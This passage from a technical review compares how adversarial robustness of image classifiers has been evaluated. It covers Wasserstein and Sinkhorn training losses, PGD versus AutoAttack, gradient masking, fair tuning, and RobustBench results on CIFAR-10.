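*Robust Alignment* (2026) instead varies the size of the training attack from image to image. It argues that weaker attacks on images near a decision boundary improve clean accuracy and hardly affect robustness. This could help SAT on CIFAR-100, where its main weakness is low accuracy on clean images and under small attacks. The effect may differ for attacks of 16/255 and above, where SAT has its advantage.

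## How far the reported accuracy curves can be trusted

The accuracy curves for these losses come from experiments that differ in almost every setting. The table lists the main ones, with the number of attack steps in brackets where the paper states it.

| Experiment | Data and network | Attacks | Norm and unit of size | Tuning and repeats | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST pixels, small ELU network | PGD (15) | ℓ2, ℓ∞; share of mean norm | rivals' r matched to WRM's average move | no |
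| Wang, Gao and Xie | image features, linear | PGD (15) | ℓ1, ℓ2; feature distance | heuristic solver for Wasserstein | no |
| Yang and colleagues | MNIST pixels, LeNet; CIFAR-10 features, linear | FGSM, PGD (20–30), MIM (30) | ℓ2, ℓ∞; rescaled pixels or features | learning rates differ by loss | no |
| Xu and Zhu, features | CIFAR-10 features, linear | PGD | ℓ2; share of mean norm | same λ for all | no |
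| Xu and Zhu, networks | MNIST, LeNet-5; CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | same λ for all; 5 runs on CIFAR-10 | no |
| Wang | MNIST and CIFAR-10 pixels, small ELU network | PGD | ℓ2; share of mean norm | stated 4% cap on training changes | no |
| *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* | MNIST and two similar sets, small ELU network | PGD (15) | ℓ2, ℓ∞; share of mean norm | same ρ for all | no |
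| Bui and colleagues | MNIST, small network; CIFAR, ResNet-18 | PGD (200) | ℓ∞; pixels | same training r | at the training size |
| Birrell and Ebrahimi | CIFAR, ResNet-18 | PGD (200) | ℓ∞; pixels | most baselines copied | at one size |
| Bouniot and colleagues | CIFAR, ResNet-20 and WideResNet | PGD (10), trust region | ℓ∞; pixels | σ chosen on the reported scores | later, by others, at 8/255 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD, AutoAttack | ℓ∞; pixels | last epoch; 3 runs | at 4, 6 and 8/255 |

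### Which curves can be compared

Accuracy curves for feature perturbations and pixel perturbations can't share a perturbation-size axis, because a distance in feature space has no fixed equivalent in pixel space. A perturbation size reported as a fraction of the mean norm can be converted to a pixel distance only if the paper states the range of the pixel values.

The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are the easiest to compare across papers, though network size and stopping time still differ. Only Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack at more than one perturbation size. None of these experiments used AutoAttack on a network trained with a Sinkhorn penalty on the data, so the evidence for those losses comes from PGD and weaker attacks.

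Plainly trained networks offer a way to calibrate the MNIST results, since no robust loss is involved:

| Plainly trained network | Stated ℓ∞ size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, revised | 0.05 | 34.3% |
| Xu and Zhu | 0.05 | 96.5% |
| Xu and Zhu | 0.10 | 89.0% |
| Birrell and Ebrahimi | 0.10 | 25.4% |

At each size, two ordinary networks differ in accuracy by more than 60 points, a larger gap than almost any between losses on MNIST. Pixel scaling could explain part of this. If Xu and Zhu divided the pixels by their standard deviation, about 0.31, a stated size of 0.10 would be 0.03 in the usual units. But scaling makes the gap at 0.05 harder to explain, because Yang and colleagues used a pixel range that would halve their true perturbation size. The architecture, the training and the strength of the attack must matter too. A Sinkhorn network from one of these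 papers therefore can't be ranked against a Wasserstein network from another.

The same r can also describe different threats. For example, it can limit the perturbation to each image or only the average perturbation across images. *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2025) adds an entropy term to an attack with an average limit so that it uses less of the perturbation budget on images the network already misclassifies.

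### Masked gradients

Masked gradients can make a network look robust even when small changes to the input would make it misclassify. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before it classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The measured accuracy at moderate perturbation sizes would then be close to the clean accuracy. An attacker can get around this by skipping the rounding when computing the gradient and restoring it when checking the prediction.

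*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks designed around the masking broke six of those completely and one partly. PGD training held up much better. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) called it the only empirical white-box defence from two major conferences that year that later attacks had not undermined. The AutoAttack results of 2020 showed that the problem had persisted.

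Recent tools check for gradient masking before they run the full attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, compares the results of white-box and black-box attacks and sets a threshold of 0.15 on the discrepancy. If a network resists gradient attacks but fails against attacks that don't use gradients, its gradients are probably misleading. A threshold of 15 points would catch a badly flawed evaluation, but many of the differences between losses are below five points, so a network could pass this check and still appear more robust than another because the attack was weak.

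*Auto-ART* also uses the first-order stationary condition, which estimates from the gradient at the attack's final image how much further the loss could rise within the ball. A value near zero can mean that the attack has reached a peak or that the gradient has vanished, so it has to be read together with the loss and the prediction.

### Checks on a whole curve

Five checks need little more than extra attack runs:

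- Accuracy must not rise with r.
- Accuracy must approach zero at very large sizes, or at least fall to the level of guessing. The default ℓ∞ sizes in *Auto-ART* run from 0.01 to 0.3, which on CIFAR-10 goes past the point where most images become unrecognisable.
- In a white-box test, accuracy must not be lower under one step than under many.
- Accuracy must settle as the attacker adds steps and random restarts.
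- The steps must be long enough in total to cross the ball. A random start may lie on the wrong side, so the attack needs a total length of at least 2r, and preferably several times that.

MNIST curves seem to need more restarts than CIFAR-10 curves, based on results from Zheng and colleagues. At r = 0.3, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 92.5% accuracy after one run of PGD. The attack by Zheng and colleagues, which moves the test images together and pushes them away from the original data distribution, left about 90.5% after one run and 88.7% after 50 restarts. On the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, accuracy was 44.98% after a single run and 44.71% after ten restarts on a secret version of the network.

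Restarts make an attack stronger because an image counts as robust only if it survives every run. If each run has a 10% chance of breaking an image, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 runs breaks it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

Even a long PGD attack can rank losses in the wrong order. In Birrell and Ebrahimi's CIFAR-10 results, accuracy is 2.0 to 5.6 points higher under 200-step PGD than under AutoAttack, depending on the defence. ARMOR-MART is more accurate than ARMOR-TRADES under PGD (56.2% to 53.8%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (50.6% to 51.8%).

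The first results of Yang and colleagues failed several of these checks. According to the appendix to that version, "during model initialization" meant that they computed the attacks on untrained weights. They tested every loss on the same altered images to make the comparison fair, but a fair test runs the same attack procedure on each network separately, even if the resulting images differ. Each of the 30 PGD steps on LeNet was also r/30 long, so the attack could reach a distance of r only if every step pointed the same way.

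In Xu and Zhu's newer results, accuracy falls steadily as r grows. Their attack cuts a plainly trained CIFAR-10 network to 9% accuracy, which shows that it works on that network. This is weaker evidence that it works on the Sinkhorn networks, which still have about 65% accuracy at the largest r tested. Testing them at larger r until their accuracy reaches zero would be a stronger check.

### Why noise-trained networks need the checks

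One cause of masked gradients is randomness at test time. If a defence adds fresh noise before each prediction, a gradient computed with one noise draw is a poor guide to the next prediction. Networks trained on noisy samples normally add no noise at test time, so this cause does not apply to them, but their training can still produce misleading gradients.

Langevin sampling and WRM use the network's own gradients to find altered images with a high loss. Training can lower the loss on those images by moving the errors further from the original images, or by changing the gradients so that the search no longer finds the errors. Training on FGSM images sometimes changes the gradients in this way. A longer search makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, and a PGD test that follows the same gradients may miss the same errors. The dual method uses no pixel gradients, so training with it doesn't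 directly encourage gradient masking.

The noisy samples also miss most of the region the attacker searches. With ε = 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, nearly every noisy copy is at an ℓ2 distance of about 8.8 from its original image, while a standard ℓ2 attack searches within 0.5. Training on these distant copies does not directly constrain the shape of the loss near the image, where PGD relies on a useful gradient.

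AutoAttack's Square Attack is a good test for both problems because it uses no gradients. Adversarial images made using a separately trained network would be another. If either test finds errors that white-box PGD misses, the PGD accuracy curve is too high.

### Fair tuning

A sound attack can still give a misleading comparison if the losses have different strengths. Suppose loss A and loss B produce these accuracies, in per cent:

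| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak setting | 94 | 78 | 62 | 46 |
| A, strong setting | 86 | 76 | 66 | 56 |
| B, strong setting | 85 | 74.6 | 64.2 | 53.8 |

The middle row shows that A is better than B at every perturbation size when both losses give up a similar amount of clean accuracy. A reader who saw only the first and last rows, where the curves cross at about 6.4/255, might conclude that B is the better loss for large attacks.

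The CIFAR-10 test by Xu and Zhu has the same weakness. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 with λ = 10 for every robust method except the plain baseline, and with ε = 0.025 for the Sinkhorn methods. Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD, in per cent, and training time:

| Training | Clean | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.7 | 63.7 | 27.5 | 9.3 | 19 |
| WRM | 93.7 | 68.7 | 34.9 | 13.7 | 195 |
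| Dual | 85.9 | 78.6 | 69.8 | 60.3 | 85 |
| Langevin | 87.9 | 81.5 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 711 |
| WFR | 88.9 | 82.7 | 74.8 | 65.9 | 1,022 |

If straight lines join the reported points, the WRM and WFR curves cross at a perturbation size of about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step. WRM is more accurate below that size and far less accurate above it. But WRM lost no clean accuracy, while the Sinkhorn methods lost between five and eight percentage points.

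The methods used the same λ but did not perturb images equally strongly. After 20 steps, the noise in a Langevin copy has a standard deviation of about 0.16 per pixel value and a total length of about 8.9. WRM's 20 steps move an image only about 0.18 where the loss has a slope of 2, about a fiftieth of that distance. A WRM network trained with a smaller λ to about 88% clean accuracy would be a fairer comparison, as would a noise-only control.

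The table also suggests that the reweighting in WFR adds little robustness. WFR is more accurate than Langevin sampling by about the same amount on clean images (1.0 points) as under attack (1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 points), and it takes 1.4 times as long to train.

On MNIST, the comparison is fairer because all five methods have a clean accuracy of about 99%. At a stated ℓ∞ size of 0.15, accuracy is 72.3% with plain training, 70.8% with WRM, 78.7% with the dual method, 82.2% with Langevin sampling and 82.7% with WFR. This is better evidence that the Sinkhorn samplers help, although it is hard to tell how strongly each method altered the training images when clean accuracy is so close to 100%. WRM is also a weak baseline, since it did slightly worse than plain training.

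Xu and Zhu varied λ on MNIST and report that WFR at its worst setting had a lower error rate than WRM at its best (10.9% against 12.9% at perturbation size 0.10). The sweep covered only λ = 20, 2 and 1, and WRM's error was still falling at λ = 1, so a smaller λ might reduce it further. The two-point margin is also not much larger than the variation between tests. At λ = 1, the error rates of WFR and Langevin sampling were 7.4% and 7.6% in the main test but 8.8% for both in the sweep.

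Another option is to match the average training perturbation, as Wang set out to do with the 4% cap, but most of the movement in Sinkhorn copies is noise. Matching clean accuracy avoids that problem and needs no common unit. It requires training several networks per loss at different strengths and choosing the strength and stopping time on images outside the test set.

A rough interpolation between Liu and colleagues' results for PGD training at 8/255 and at 12/255 suggests that, at the same clean accuracy as SR-WDRO, PGD training would have about 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. That would reduce SR-WDRO's lead from 2.4 points to about 1.6.

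Clean accuracy also depends on the architecture, so *VanillaBench* (2026) looks up the accuracy that each robust network's architecture reaches with ordinary training. Subtracting the robust network's clean accuracy from this figure shows how much accuracy that architecture loses when trained for robustness. When two papers use different networks, this difference is more informative than clean accuracy alone.

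### The best CIFAR-10 networks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published networks. According to *VanillaBench*, its CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 has 98 networks, published between 2018 and 2024. The CIFAR-100 list at the same size has 38, and the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ2 attacks at 0.5 has 20. Each list covers one perturbation size, so a high rank does not imply high accuracy at other sizes.

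*Auto-ART* tested ten networks from the main CIFAR-10 list, with scores from 43.21% to 70.69%. The top one comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which uses the TRADES loss from 2019 and 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. AutoAttack results at 8/255 show how far it is ahead of the losses discussed earlier:

| Training | Network | Extra images | AutoAttack accuracy |
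|---|---|---|---|
| SR-WDRO, last epoch | ResNet-18 | none | 44.1% |
| SAT | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 50.7% |
| ARMOR-TRADES | ResNet-18 | none | 51.8% |
| TRADES, original | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.1% |
| UDR-TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 54.5% |
| TRADES, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 67.3% |
| TRADES, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.7% |

The smaller of the two 2023 networks has fewer weights than the original TRADES network but scores 14 points higher. Most of that gain must come from the synthetic images and the longer, better training that goes with them. Using a much larger network and 30 million more images adds 3.4 points. By comparison, UDR added 0.6 points to TRADES in a direct test, and ARMOR's 2.7-point lead over TRADES is measured against a baseline copied from another paper.

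In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how network size, dataset size and image quality affect robustness. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their scaling laws predict that accuracy will rise slowly and plateau near 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would also plateau near there, because some attacked images no longer show their original class.

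A better loss might still add a point or two of accuracy to a network trained on this much data. The fine-tuning results of Bai and colleagues are discouraging under the usual per-image limit, but a fair test would train a network from scratch with each loss on the same synthetic data.
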